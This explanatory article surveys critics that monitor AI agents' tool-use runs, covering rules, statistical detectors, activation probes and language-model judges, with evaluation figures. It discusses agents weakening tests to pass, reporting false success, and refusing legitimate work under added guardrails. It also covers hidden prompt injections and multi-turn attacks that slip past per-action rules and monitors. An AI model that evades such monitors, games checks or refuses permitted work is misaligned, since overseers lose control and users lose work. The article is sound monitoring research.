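# Rule-based, statistical, logical and language-model critics in AI agents: what each catches and misses

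## What is a critic, and what does it mean for an agent to monitor itself?

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a task by calling tools over several steps. It might search a database, send an email or run a program, then read the result and choose its next action. A critic is a component that reads some or all of this activity and raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The four main kinds of critic are rules written in advance, statistical models of normal behaviour, logical checkers, and language models that judge the agent's activity. Some critics sit outside the agent, while others are the agent's own model, asked to review what it has just done.

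People can do this job too, but they tire of it. Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, paid 1,053 testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session for approval. The testers stopped 13.6% of these commands, and an automated critic stopped 89%, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The testers had no stake in the test projects, so careful people reviewing their own work may well do better. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells Claude Code.

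### A run and five ways to spoil it

In a hypothetical example, a manager asks a company's invoice-paying agent to pay the March invoice from a paper supplier. The agent reads the invoice, looks up the supplier in the company's records, gets the manager's approval, makes the payment and reports that it has paid. The recorded sequence of messages, tool calls and tool results is called a run, or trace.

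*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026), a study of agents that handle medical records, represents a run as τ = (g, s₁, …, sₙ, a), where g is the task, each s is a step and a is the final answer. Each step consists of the agent's reasoning, its tool call and the observation that the tool returns.

The invoice agent can go wrong in many ways. These five differ enough to be useful:

- Fault A: it pays without approval.
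- Fault B: it takes the account number from an email instead of the supplier record.
- Fault C: it repeats the supplier lookup 40 times.
- Fault D: it reports a payment that failed.
- Fault E: it misreads the request and pays the wrong invoice.

Fault A can be a silent fault, meaning one that leaves the required end result intact. The right supplier receives the right sum, although the procedure was wrong. Software often lets this happen. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) simulates a customer-support desk whose refund tool pays out even if the agent has skipped the eligibility check, "exactly as a real payments API would". Fault B might send money to a fraudster who has emailed "new bank details", or it might do no harm if the email is genuine. Fault C wastes time and adds to the computing bill but may still end in a correct payment. Fault D is a false success: the agent reports that the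 task is done when it is not.

A critic often receives only part of the run, called its view. One critic might get the request and the final report, while another gets every step. The view limits what a critic can detect. Suppose an agent makes a payment without approval, then writes the same report it would have written with approval. A critic that reads only the report can't distinguish the two cases because its input is identical. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) states the general rule that if two partial runs look the same in a view but call for different answers, no monitor confined to that view can answer correctly for both.

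A critic's view can be small and still be good. To check for fault A, the critic needs a record of the payment and a trustworthy yes-or-no record of approval tied to the right invoice, but it doesn't need the manager's password. If the view leaves out the account number, however, the critic can't detect fault B.

### Observing, judging, responding

A critic's alarm is useful only if it leads to a response. Critics usually work in a loop, observing an action, judging it and triggering a response. A critic can prevent harm if it acts before the tool call executes, but if it reads the run afterwards it can only report the problem or prompt a repair.

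*AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a small programming language for this loop. Each rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. In one example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to Bob. The trigger is the attempt to transfer money, the check is whether the recipient is outside the family, and the enforcement is to pause until the user confirms. Other enforcements stop the agent, run a preset action, or have a language model re-examine the situation before the agent continues.

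Claude Code's "auto mode" is an example of this loop in a product. Willison's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) dates it to 24 March 2026. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a sequence of checks. Fixed rules allow tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads, and edits inside the project folder pass as well. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate language model that decides whether to allow each one.

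The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to make a bad decision, and removes tool results because a web page or file may contain hostile instructions. But without tool results, if the agent tries to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent found the job's name in a query or made it up.

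When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer alternative. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the decision goes back to a person. Anthropic made this the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced the same change for most of its Claude apps.

### Where the idea comes from

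AI researchers used the word "critic" in this sense long before language models. *EM-ONE*, Singh's doctoral thesis at MIT (2005), traces the idea back to the General Problem Solver of 1960, which compared the present situation with its goal and acted to reduce the difference. Its inventors also described a second copy of the program that would work on the first copy's knowledge instead of on an outside problem. In 1973, Gerald Sussman's HACKER added a library of critics that looked for known bugs in plans, such as a later step that undoes an earlier one.

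Singh's supervisor Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, proposed a "critic-selector" model of the human mind in *The Emotion Machine* (2005). In this model, a critic recognises a type of problem and activates a "Way to Think" that suits it, so it chooses what the mind should try next as well as objecting. When a problem seems unfamiliar, the mind tries describing it differently; when a problem seems too complex, it tries a simpler one. Another of Minsky's critics recognises "I've repeated the same thing several times", which is almost exactly fault C.

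EM-ONE turned part of this into a program that steered two simulated robots assembling a table. Singh arranged its "mental critics" in six layers and built the lowest three. Reactive critics proposed actions, deliberative critics worked out consequences, and reflective critics searched a trace of the system's recent reasoning for mistakes. In one scene, a robot tries to attach a table leg, but its partner misunderstands and starts taking the table apart. A reflective critic can then trace the trouble to the false assumption that the partner had seen enough to infer the plan. Separate "metacritics" decided which critics to run. The reflective critics are the closest precursors of the critics in today's agents, since they too worked from a record of what the system had done.

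The psychology paper *Metamemory* (Nelson and Narens, 1990) divides thinking into an object-level, which does the work, and a meta-level, which holds a model of that work. Monitoring is the flow of information from the object-level to the meta-level. Control is the flow in the other direction, which starts, continues or stops an action. Either can exist without the other. A critic that only logs alarms monitors the invoice agent, while one that can hold back the payment also controls it.

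In *Knowing When to Critique*, Hou, Chang and colleagues (2025) apply this division to language models. One prompt assesses an answer but may not rewrite it, and another makes the corrections. They argue that systems which merge the two tend to "correct" answers that were already sound. This is a practical concern for an agent that moves money, because a needless correction can itself be a fault.

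### Three meanings of self-monitoring

A developer who says that an agent "checks its own work" could mean any of three arrangements.

In one form of self-monitoring, the same model judges its action within the same conversation. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of this. In the first, the model produces an action and rates it in a single reply. In the second, the action appears in the conversation as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. With the invoice agent, the user might ask after the payment, "Was that payment safe?"

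The same model can also judge the action in a fresh context. Someone opens a new conversation, pastes in the proposed payment for review, and asks for a verdict. Nothing in the layout of this conversation marks the payment as the model's own action. This matters because Khullar and colleagues found that models often rate the same action more leniently when it appears as their own.

In the remaining arrangement, the critic is a separate component inside the agent system, such as Claude Code's classifier. It has its own instructions and input, and it can often block actions. It may be a language model, even one from the same developer, or twenty lines of ordinary code. This is self-monitoring by the system as a whole, but not by the model that acts.

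It is debatable whether any of these counts as self-monitoring. *Reflective Artificial Intelligence* (Lewis and Sarkadi, 2023) separates feedback from reflection. It classes an older design, the "critic agent", as feedback because the critic helps the agent learn from results, but the agent has no model of itself to reason about. By that standard, a rule that blocks an unapproved payment gives the agent feedback but no self-knowledge. This may not matter much for catching faults, since the rule blocks the payment either way.

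Self-knowledge isn't always accurate either. Nelson and Narens treat people as imperfect instruments for measuring their own minds. In one experiment they drew on, people studied each item until they were sure they would recall it perfectly, but they recalled 49% on the test. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Metacognition* describes a possible source of such errors: when people reason in a hurry, an answer that comes easily creates the illusion that it is correct.

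### Four kinds of critic

Singh reproduces a chart in which Minsky matched methods of reasoning to problems. Statistics suits problems with many causes that each contribute a little, such as telling whether a patch of an image shows skin or cloud. Logic suits problems with a few causes arranged in a complicated way, such as verifying a program that a single wrong bit can break. Agents face both kinds of problem, so it is reasonable to expect more than one kind of critic.

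A rule critic checks a run against conditions that someone wrote in advance, such as "no payment unless an approval came first". It can be a few lines of code. According to *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), most defences that ship with tool-using agents are rule critics.

A statistical critic scores a run with a model fitted to data, usually records of earlier runs, and flags any score past a threshold. Developers don't have to list the possible faults. If the supplier lookup normally happens once or twice in a run, forty lookups will produce an extreme score.

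A logical critic uses deduction to check actions or statements against a formal specification or against each other. For example, a specification might require that someone with authority approve each invoice before it is paid, and a general-purpose engine then tests each run against that requirement. Logical critics overlap with rule-based ones, since some rule engines also keep track of earlier steps, but a logical critic's requirements are written in a formal language that defines exactly what each one means.

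A language-model critic is a language model that developers have prompted or trained to judge an agent's run in words. It can compare the manager's request with the invoice that the agent paid, even if no one has defined "the right invoice" in code. But because the critic is itself a language model, it can misread the request just as the agent did.

### Unusual and wrong

An anomaly here is behaviour that a critic should flag, whether or not it is rare. An agent that looks up a supplier three times because the database keeps timing out is behaving unusually but correctly. Fault E may look routine because the agent reads an invoice, finds the supplier, obtains approval, pays and reports, but it does all this for the wrong invoice. If the agent makes the same mistake every month, the fault is even typical of its behaviour.

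Mohammadi tested a rule that required the standard order of tool calls. It caught all 50 scripted runs in which the agent used the wrong tool and raised no false alarms on the scripted correct runs. But it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by a real language-model agent that the test's main checker had passed. That checker has gaps, so some of the 27 may contain real faults, but the agent clearly often worked in a different order without breaking the checker's rules.

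### Counting hits and false alarms

Suppose a critic reads 200 runs of the invoice agent, and people who have studied the runs know that 40 are faulty.

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty runs | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Sound runs | 16 | 144 | 160 |
| Total | 46 | 154 | 200 |

Recall is the share of faulty runs that the critic flags, here 30 of 40, or 75%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound runs that it flags, here 16 of 160, or 10%. Precision is the share of flagged runs that are faulty, here 30 of 46, or about 65%. Prevalence is the share of all runs that are faulty, here 40 of 200, or 20%. When prevalence falls, precision falls too, even if the critic stays the same.

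Recall, the share of faulty runs a critic flags, means little on its own. One small language model in Mohammadi's tests flagged 99% of the faulty runs, but it also flagged all 100 sound ones.

Most critics can be set to raise fewer false alarms but miss more real problems, or the reverse. Anthropic's classifier starts with a quick filter, which on its own blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. A slower second check of the actions it flagged cut false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%. The miss rates are rough because they are based on only 52 dangerous actions.

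When a critic gives scores instead of yes-or-no verdicts, researchers often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty run scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one. Suppose two faulty runs score 0.9 and 0.4, and three sound runs score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The faulty run scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a faulty and a sound run, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5, and scoring every faulty run above every sound one gives 1. The AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold for raising an alarm, so a critic with a high AUROC can still raise far too many alarms if someone sets that threshold too low.

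## What do predefined rules catch, and where do they fail?

Most of the strengths and weaknesses of rule-based critics arise because their designers must decide in advance which events matter and what counts as a violation.

### Two rules for the invoice agent

An AgentSpec rule has a trigger, a check and an enforcement. The check is a list of predicates, short functions that return true or false, and the rule fires only if all of them return true. Wang and colleagues attach the rules to the agent's loop at three points: before an action runs, after its result comes back, and when the agent finishes.

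Two rules for the invoice agent might look like this, with "!" meaning "not":

```
rule @require_approval
trigger pay_invoice
check !invoice_has_approval
enforce stop
end

rule @check_account
trigger pay_invoice
check !account_matches_supplier_record
enforce user_inspection
end
```

The first rule catches fault A, paying without approval. The second catches fault B, using an account number from an email, whenever that number differs from the one on record. If the two numbers match, the rule misses the fault, but the money still goes to the right account.

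Both rules run before a payment, so they miss fault C, where the 40 supplier lookups never trigger a payment. They also miss fault D, where the false report comes after the payment. They usually miss fault E too, because if the agent picked the wrong invoice and the manager approved it without looking closely, the approval exists and the account matches. The first rule catches fault E only if the manager approved one invoice and the agent paid another.

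Other common types of rule fill some of these gaps:

| Type of rule | Example | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Schema check | The amount must be a positive number | A valid but wrong amount |
| Allow-list | Pay only suppliers in the company's records | The wrong supplier from the list |
| Budget | Stop when the run has cost $2 | A cheap mistake |
| Loop limit | Stop after five identical lookups (fault C) | Lookups that differ slightly each time |
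| Keyword pattern | If the report contains "paid", the payment tool must have returned "success" (fault D) | A report that says "settled" |

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested a rule similar to the last one. It flags a run if the agent's answer reports a result that only a tool could have supplied, even though no tool returned anything. On 734 runs without a tool call, a language-model judge agreed with 96% of the rule's alarms, but the rule missed about a third of the runs that the judge flagged.

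Schema checks are much less effective against arguments that are valid but wrong. Gurram replaced one argument in the first tool call of a run with a wrong but valid one, such as Manchester for London. Across 1,085 pairs of runs, the error rate was 52.4% without the swap and 74.5% with it. In a separate replay, a rule that looked for schema and tool errors fired on 3.2% of the runs with a swapped argument and 3.5% of the same tasks without one. The rule couldn't detect the swaps because the corrupted calls ran normally.

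### The case for rules

Rules are fast. Wang and colleagues found that evaluating an AgentSpec rule's predicates took one to three milliseconds, while the coding agent the rule guarded took 25 seconds on average to finish a task. Rules also always give the same verdict for the same input.

People can also read and correct rules. Ma, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AutoSpec*, showed ten practitioners the verdicts of a rule set and a language-model classifier, with an explanation for each verdict. The practitioners rated how easily they could improve each system, giving the rules 4.83 and the classifier 2.73 on a five-point scale. One participant worried that changing the classifier's prompt might accidentally unblock other dangerous calls.

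Perhaps the most useful property of a rule is that the agent's misreadings don't affect it. The account rule compares a number in a tool call with a number in a database, and it does so in the same way even if the agent mistakes a fraudster's email for a genuine one.

This holds only if the rule really is code. *Guardian Agent Bench* (Naik, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes its three checks on tool calls as "lightweight, rule-based guardrails". They turned 30 of 151 failed runs into successes and spoiled only 2 of 429 good ones. But all three run on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model, so the result is little evidence of how rules written as code perform.

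A crude rule can stop an entire data pipeline in ADP-MA, a data-processing system described in *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (Khurana, 2026). Language-model agents write the code for each stage of the pipeline, while a separate monitor tracks row counts, missing values and cost without making any model calls. When one of these numbers passes a configurable threshold, the monitor can issue a warning, pause or abort the pipeline, or trigger a retry.

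Suppose an agent joins a table of 1,000 orders to a customer table that accidentally lists every customer 20 times. The result has 20,000 rows. Each row looks like a real order and the code raises no error, but every sales total is 20 times too high. A language model that reads a sample of the rows may find nothing wrong, but a row-count check catches the problem. The same check also catches a filter that silently drops 95% of the rows. However, it can't tell a faulty join from one that is supposed to multiply rows, so someone has to choose a sensible threshold.

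### How much is better than chance?

A rule that makes an agent withhold answers will reduce the number of wrong answers it gives, even if the rule withholds them at random. Gurram's test of a three-layer monitor shows why this matters.

The first layer makes the agent abstain (give no answer) at the second schema or tool error. The second layer logs words that express uncertainty but takes no action. The third makes the agent abstain if its answer contains a number that no tool returned. Together, these checks take a median of 7 microseconds per run, compared with 3.6 seconds for the language model.

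On 600 tasks with the model GPT-4o-mini, the monitor abstained on 33.5% of tasks, and the share of tasks with a wrong answer fell from 55.8% to 32.8%. This looks like a large improvement. But an agent that abstained on a random 33.5% of tasks would still answer 66.5% of them, and about 55.8% of those answers would be wrong. The share of all tasks with a wrong answer would then be

0.665 × 55.8% ≈ 37.1%.

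Random abstention would therefore have achieved 18.7 points of the 23-point fall. The rules added about 4.3.

Even those 4.3 points are doubtful. They depend on a crude scoring method that accepts an answer if it shares a few words with a reference text, and the reference texts in this test describe the task without giving the correct answer. Gurram later built a stricter checker that works out what the tools should have returned. The monitor abstained on 186 of the 475 tasks this checker could verify. The unmonitored agent had answered 100 of those 186 wrongly, but 186 tasks chosen at random would have included about 130 wrong answers. The comparison is noisy because the monitored and unmonitored runs were separate, and two identical runs of this model disagree on about 15% of the labels. Still, it provides no evidence that the monitor picked out wrong answers, and Gurram withdrew an earlier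 claim that the monitor reduced hallucination on every tool-calling model.

The layers differed a lot by the cruder scoring. In the cases where the error rule made the agent abstain, the unmonitored agent was wrong 85% of the time, compared with an average of 56%. The figure was only 24% for the rule about unsupported numbers, partly because that rule mistook list numbering and parts of dates for invented data.

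The error rule also succeeded in large part because the agent's instructions happened to omit the format that each tool expected, which made malformed calls common. When Gurram supplied the formats, the rule fired on only 2.7% of runs, and the monitor as a whole did worse than random abstention.

### Cases that nobody wrote down

In the original AgentSpec tests, rules stopped a robot in a simulated household from carrying out any dangerous tasks in ten categories. Without rules, it carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks in a category, such as pouring water onto a laptop. The rules reduced the share of safe tasks it completed only slightly, from 58.6% to 54.3%. One rule, which allows pouring only onto objects listed as safe to get wet, handled 96 dangerous scenarios on its own.

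However, Wang and colleagues wrote these rules from descriptions of the risks being tested. Ma and colleagues later tried expert-written AgentSpec rules on 100 robot runs of their own, using tasks from the same benchmark. The rules raised no false alarms but caught only 17 of the 52 unsafe runs. Ma and colleagues also counted behaviour such as handling fragile objects with too much force as unsafe, so the two results aren't directly comparable. Still, they suggest how much a rule set's score depends on whether its writer anticipated the dangers in the test.

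Rules can also flag harmless programs. In the AgentSpec tests on code, 333 programs broke a rule, but the researchers inspected them and judged 58 harmless, which gives a precision of about 83%. Those 58 included all 24 programs flagged for unpacking stored Python objects, which is a common route for attacks but was safe in these cases.

Matching can also be too narrow. A rule that looks for one deletion command misses a program that deletes the same files with another command. When Wang and colleagues had OpenAI's o1 model write rules from examples, its rules often covered only the sensitive files in those examples and missed similar ones. It could also write rules that were far too broad. When asked to prevent dangerous pouring, it banned all pouring, including watering a houseplant. Its rules for coding agents still caught 87% of the risky programs in new scenarios.

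Some harm can't be detected by checking each action separately. Suppose someone asks the invoice agent on Monday to update a supplier's bank details, and on Friday to pay that supplier's approved invoice. If the new details belong to a fraudster, the payment still passes both invoice rules, because the account matches the one on record. A rule that checks the run's history could connect the two requests, and temporal logic is a precise way to write such a rule.

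In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this weakness with MT-AgentRisk, a benchmark that splits a harmful task into requests that each look permissible. AgentSpec's rules never fired, and the attacks succeeded in 80% to 100% of runs, depending on the model.

### Moving rules to new tools

The same paper tests whether rules written for one set of tools work on another. Its test of AgentSpec is fairly credible because all three of AgentSpec's creators took part, although they were also proposing a replacement.

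The test used four suites of tasks from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data that an agent reads. The suites cover office work, banking, the messaging service Slack and travel. For each suite, the researchers wrote rules that block an action if it changes something and involves a person, account or other target that the task never authorised. They also blocked changes to the agent itself that nobody had requested. They then applied each set of rules to all four suites and recorded the share of hidden instructions that led to a blocked action:

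| Rules written for | Office | Banking | Slack | Travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 6% | 0% | 0% | 2% |
| Banking | 0% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Slack | 0% | 0% | 40% | 0% |
| Travel | 20% | 0% | 0% | 2% |

Ten of the twelve transfers caught nothing because the Slack rules check for a tool called `send_channel_message`, while the office agent uses `send_email`. The lists of authorised targets don't carry over either.

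The researchers attribute the low scores on the diagonal, where each suite is tested with its own rules, to the agents, which usually ignored the hidden instructions and so left the rules nothing to block. If so, the banking and travel suites provide little evidence about whether rules transfer between suites, because even their own rules caught only 2%. Slack provides the clearest evidence, since its own rules caught 40% and the other three sets caught none. In the office suite, the travel rules caught more than the office rules did, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that rules catch nearly every violation in the suite they were written for.

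The researchers compared the rules with a monitor called DART, which reads the agent model's hidden state. This is a long list of numbers that the model computes as it processes text. Let h₀ be the hidden state at the start and hᵢ₊₁ the state after message or tool result i. DART measures each change along a direction u, which the researchers fit to separate harmful runs from harmless ones, and adds the changes up:

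Aₜ = Σ (hᵢ₊₁ − hᵢ) · u = (hₜ₊₁ − h₀) · u.

The intermediate states cancel, so the total is how far the hidden state has moved along u since the start. DART raises an alarm when the total passes a threshold, so many small shifts can trigger it together. Ordinary tool use also moves the hidden state, so DART removes from u the main directions in which harmless runs vary.

When fitted on three suites and tested on the fourth, DART scored between 0.85 and 0.96. The gap between DART and the rules is large, but the comparison favours DART because it learned from three suites while each rule set came from one. DART's detection score also may not measure the same thing as the rules' catch rate. In addition, DART needs access to the model's internals, which companies that use another company's model over the internet usually don't have.

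In the setting they were designed for, the rules sometimes stopped more attacks than DART. In the Slack suite they stopped every attack on all six models tested, while a cautious version of DART let through up to half, depending on the model. But the rules also blocked a lot of legitimate work. Only 40% of harmless tasks succeeded with one model and 10% with another, compared with 60% and 70% under DART. The list of authorised targets was based on one model's normal behaviour, and other models did the same tasks differently. On MT-AgentRisk, the same version of DART stopped every attack.

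### Learning rules from failures

One alternative to foreseeing every danger is to turn each failure into a rule. Dai and Wang (2027) tried this with coding agents in *AGENTGUARD*. They extracted one finding from each of 461 records of runs that had gone wrong, then merged the findings into 15 guardrails.

Each guardrail specifies when and at which stage of the work it applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. For example, when a test exposes a bug, the agent must not weaken the test to make it pass unless the user asked for the test to change. It should fix the bug and run the test again.

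Dai and Wang then ran Claude Code with Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 new tasks, running each task three times with the guardrails and three times without. Each task included one step designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as an unsafe request or a missing file. With the guardrails, the share of abnormal runs fell from 69.0% to 26.7%, and the share of runs that did everything correctly rose from 21.7% to 35.0%. But the agent refused or abandoned legitimate work in 19.3% of the guarded runs, which it never did without the guardrails. The reviewers could tell which runs had guardrails, which may have influenced their judgements.

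These guardrails are instructions that the agent reads, and no separate code blocks an action that breaks them. The agent can therefore misread or ignore them, so they lack the independence that makes rules attractive as critics. The results show that past failures contain reusable lessons, but they don't show how well an independent checker would enforce those lessons.

Ma and colleagues' AutoSpec keeps that independence. It starts with expert-written AgentSpec rules and runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. It finds the rules' false alarms and misses, then uses inductive logic programming, a method that learns logical rules from examples, to find predicates that separate the two. It can add or drop a condition in a rule, add an exception or create a new rule. It keeps the best revision and repeats this until nothing improves or it reaches a set limit.

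In one example from the AutoSpec paper, a rule is meant to flag every program that makes a network call. It wrongly flags nine safe programs that use a package manager to install software, so AutoSpec adds an exception for package managers. The rule also misses a program that steals passwords, because the program reaches the network in an unusual way. AutoSpec adds a second rule to catch programs that read credentials and contact an outside computer.

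Ma and colleagues trained AutoSpec on 70% of their runs and tested it on the rest:

| Held-out runs | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 100% | 91.7% | 0.957 |
| Household robot | 80.0% | 88.9% | 0.842 |

F1 combines precision and recall into one score, where 1 is perfect. The paper's headline F1 scores are higher, at 0.98 and 0.93, but the counts behind the robot score match the whole dataset, including the runs AutoSpec learned from. The held-out sets have only about 57 code runs and 30 robot runs.

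AutoSpec can only rearrange the 16 to 24 predicates that people have written for each domain. If none of them describes a new kind of harm, no revision will catch it, although the remaining failures show where someone should write a new predicate. AutoSpec also needs labelled examples, so the first failure of a new kind will probably get through. Both AutoSpec and AgentGuard were tested on new tasks of a familiar type, which is much easier than moving from Slack to email.

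## What do statistical monitors catch, and when is normal behaviour wrong?

A statistical critic learns from records of past behaviour, so it can catch faults nobody foresaw, but it treats whatever was common in those records as acceptable. Some statistical critics score one run at a time, some monitor a long series of runs for changes, and others ask the model the same question several times and look for inconsistent answers.

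### Scoring one run against a baseline

The simplest critic of this kind uses a single number. Suppose the invoice agent has looked up the supplier 1.5 times per run on average, with a standard deviation of 0.5. A run with 40 lookups (fault C) is (40 − 1.5) / 0.5 = 77 standard deviations above the average.

Most critics use many numbers, called features. *MAADBench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting anomalies in systems of several agents, uses the average, minimum, maximum and spread of call times and token counts. It also records which agent acted after which and turns the agents' text into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together.

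Someone still has to choose a threshold. If a company can accept false alarms on 10% of sound runs, it can score a set of successful past runs and put the threshold at the score that 10% of them exceed.

How much do such features reveal? Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, compared several on 660 customer-service runs, only 64 of which had succeeded:

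| What the critic measures | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Number of steps | 0.72 |
| Repeated cycles of actions | 0.67 |
| Length of the transcript | 0.64 |
| Distance of the text from that of successful runs | 0.55 |

Most of the failures were omissions, in which the agent gave up and handed the customer to a human. An agent can give up while using ordinary tools and writing ordinary sentences, so a run with an omission looks almost the same as a normal run.

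The scores also depended heavily on the setting. Failed airline runs were longer than successful ones, giving transcript length an AUROC of 0.74, but failed retail runs were slightly shorter, giving 0.46. In another comparison, which used the same agent throughout, the text measure scored 0.81 when GPT-4o played the customer and 0.55 when a smaller open model did.

### Learning the order of steps

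Averaging the embeddings of a run's steps can hide a single bad step. If nine of ten steps are normal, the average will still look fairly normal. *Trajectory Guard* (Advani, 2026) tested three standard detectors on averaged embeddings, and none scored an F1 above 0.69.

Trajectory Guard instead reads a plan one step at a time. It uses a recurrent autoencoder, a neural network that compresses the whole plan into 128 numbers and then tries to rebuild the steps from them. Advani trained it on 5,752 good plans, so it should rebuild familiar sequences well and strange ones badly, which makes a large rebuilding error a warning sign.

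This could still miss a sensible plan for the wrong task. A second part of the network therefore turns the task description into 128 numbers as well. Training pulls these numbers towards the matching plan and away from the plans for other tasks. The training objective combines the two parts:

L = L_match + 0.5 × L_rebuild

On validation data, matching alone gave an F1 of 0.82, rebuilding alone gave 0.75, and the combination gave 0.92.

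For the main test, GPT-5 inserted one to three wrong steps into good plans, such as closing the music app halfway through a request for music charts. Trajectory Guard scored an F1 of 0.88 on one dataset and 0.94 on the other, and wrongly flagged about 5% of good plans. It took 32 milliseconds per plan, while the fastest language-model judge took 557. The best language-model judge had a slightly higher F1, at 0.95.

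An inserted step that doesn't belong is easy for a sequence model to detect, and real mistakes may be less obvious. Trajectory Guard also caught 86% and 92% of the faulty runs in two outside collections, but neither contained any normal runs, so its false-alarm rate there is unknown. Such gaps in testing are common. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) audited eleven detectors and found none with a full test on a different benchmark.

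The F1 score also fell as plans got longer, from 0.96 on plans of two to five steps to 0.87 on plans of eleven or more, because 128 numbers can hold only a limited amount of detail.

*TraceAegis* (Liu, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) builds a human-readable profile from normal runs. It identifies which tools come first, which follow and which can swap places. It then splits the runs into short units, and a language model summarises the conditions under which each unit occurs. In a clinic, for example, the profile might link knee or arm pain to a referral to orthopaedics.

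A new run must then pass two checks. Its steps must have occurred in this order before, and the usual conditions must hold. The order check could catch fault A, paying without approval, if approval is a recorded tool call and always came before payment in past runs.

In one test scenario, which resembles the invoice agent, a car manufacturer's purchasing agent sorts each request by category, budget and purchasing route, then submits it. With the language model GPT-OSS-120B, TraceAegis caught 93% of abnormal runs and raised false alarms on about 6% of normal ones. The same model without the profile caught only 49% of abnormal runs. With the smaller Gemma 3, TraceAegis caught 71%, and its false-alarm rate rose to about 22%. Across five models and two scenarios, F1 ranged from 0.74 to 0.97, so TraceAegis's performance depends a lot on the language model it uses.

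Liu and colleagues also tried TraceAegis at a technology company, where testers attacked an agent that looks for software vulnerabilities. In one attack, a planted instruction made the agent write its report before it had finished verifying the code. TraceAegis flagged 132 of 140 runs with tampered sequences, a recall of 94%. Recall does not measure false alarms on the company's normal runs.

Some kinds of fault suit these critics much better than others. LumiMAS, described by Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues (2025), in *LumiMAS*, combines one autoencoder for tool counts, times and token use with another for the agents' text. Its results varied widely:

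| Fault | Recall | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| A web page lures agents into following links again and again | 94% | 6% |
| Hallucinated answers | 65% | 12% |
| Biased answers | 65% | 33% |
| False information planted in the agents' memory | 61% | 65% |

The link-following attack closely resembles fault C and leaves obvious marks in times and counts. Bias doesn't leave such marks, and Solomon and colleagues suggest this is because it comes from the model's training data, so biased and unbiased runs produce similar logs. On planted information, the combined critic was no better than guessing, although the text autoencoder alone caught 71% with a false-alarm rate of 28%.

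### Looking inside the model

A critic can also use the agent model's activations, the internal numbers that make up its hidden state. DART, the monitor from the comparison with AgentSpec's rules, does this by tracking movement in one direction. Naagarajan and Streif used every coordinate instead. If h is the activation just before a step, and μ and σ are the average and standard deviation over successful runs, the step's score is

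z = ‖(h − μ) / σ‖ / √d,

where d is the number of coordinates. This is roughly the typical distance from normal, in standard deviations. The run's score is that of its most unusual step.

This method reached an AUROC of 0.79, higher than any of the simpler features. But when Naagarajan and Streif kept only the failures without a tool error, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with a margin of error that extended almost down to 0.5, the score for random guessing.

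A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations from labelled examples. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, used one to predict whether an agent would obey an instruction that an attacker had hidden in a tool's result. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent obeyed.

These two results are compatible because AUROC averages over all pairs of faulty and sound runs, while a strict threshold depends on the few sound runs with the highest scores. Gao's test required a very high threshold because the agent had ten attempts at each case, and a false alarm on any safe attempt counted against the probe. Gao had also planned for at least 40 positive cases and considers 38 too few for a firm conclusion. In two other tests, on high-stakes messages and on refusals, critics that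 combined activations with visible text caught 64% and 72% of cases at the same 5% setting.

Setting a strict threshold also takes more data than one might expect. Suppose a company puts the threshold at the highest score among m independent sound cases. To be 95% confident that no more than 5% of future sound cases will exceed it, the company needs

0.95ᵐ ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ 59.

One of Gao's datasets had only 23 such cases, too few even for a 10% limit, so the procedure set no threshold.

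### Watching a stream for change

Some problems are too small to see in one run. If an update makes the invoice agent look up suppliers slightly more often, each run may seem fine even though the average number of lookups has risen. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that operators should keep checking whether a deployed system's behaviour has changed, since its users, tools and underlying model may all change after release.

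A classic method is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. It adds up small excesses until they become convincing:

Sₜ = max(0, Sₜ₋₁ + xₜ − μ − k).

Here xₜ is the latest measurement, μ is its normal average and k is the slack allowed for ordinary variation. The sum S starts at zero and never goes below it. The critic raises an alarm when S passes a threshold h.

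Suppose the invoice agent normally averages 1.5 lookups per run, and its developers choose k = 0.25 and h = 1:

| Day | Average lookups | Excess over 1.75 | S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | −0.15 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.4 | −0.35 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2.1 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| 5 | 1.9 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 0.45 | 1.20: alarm |

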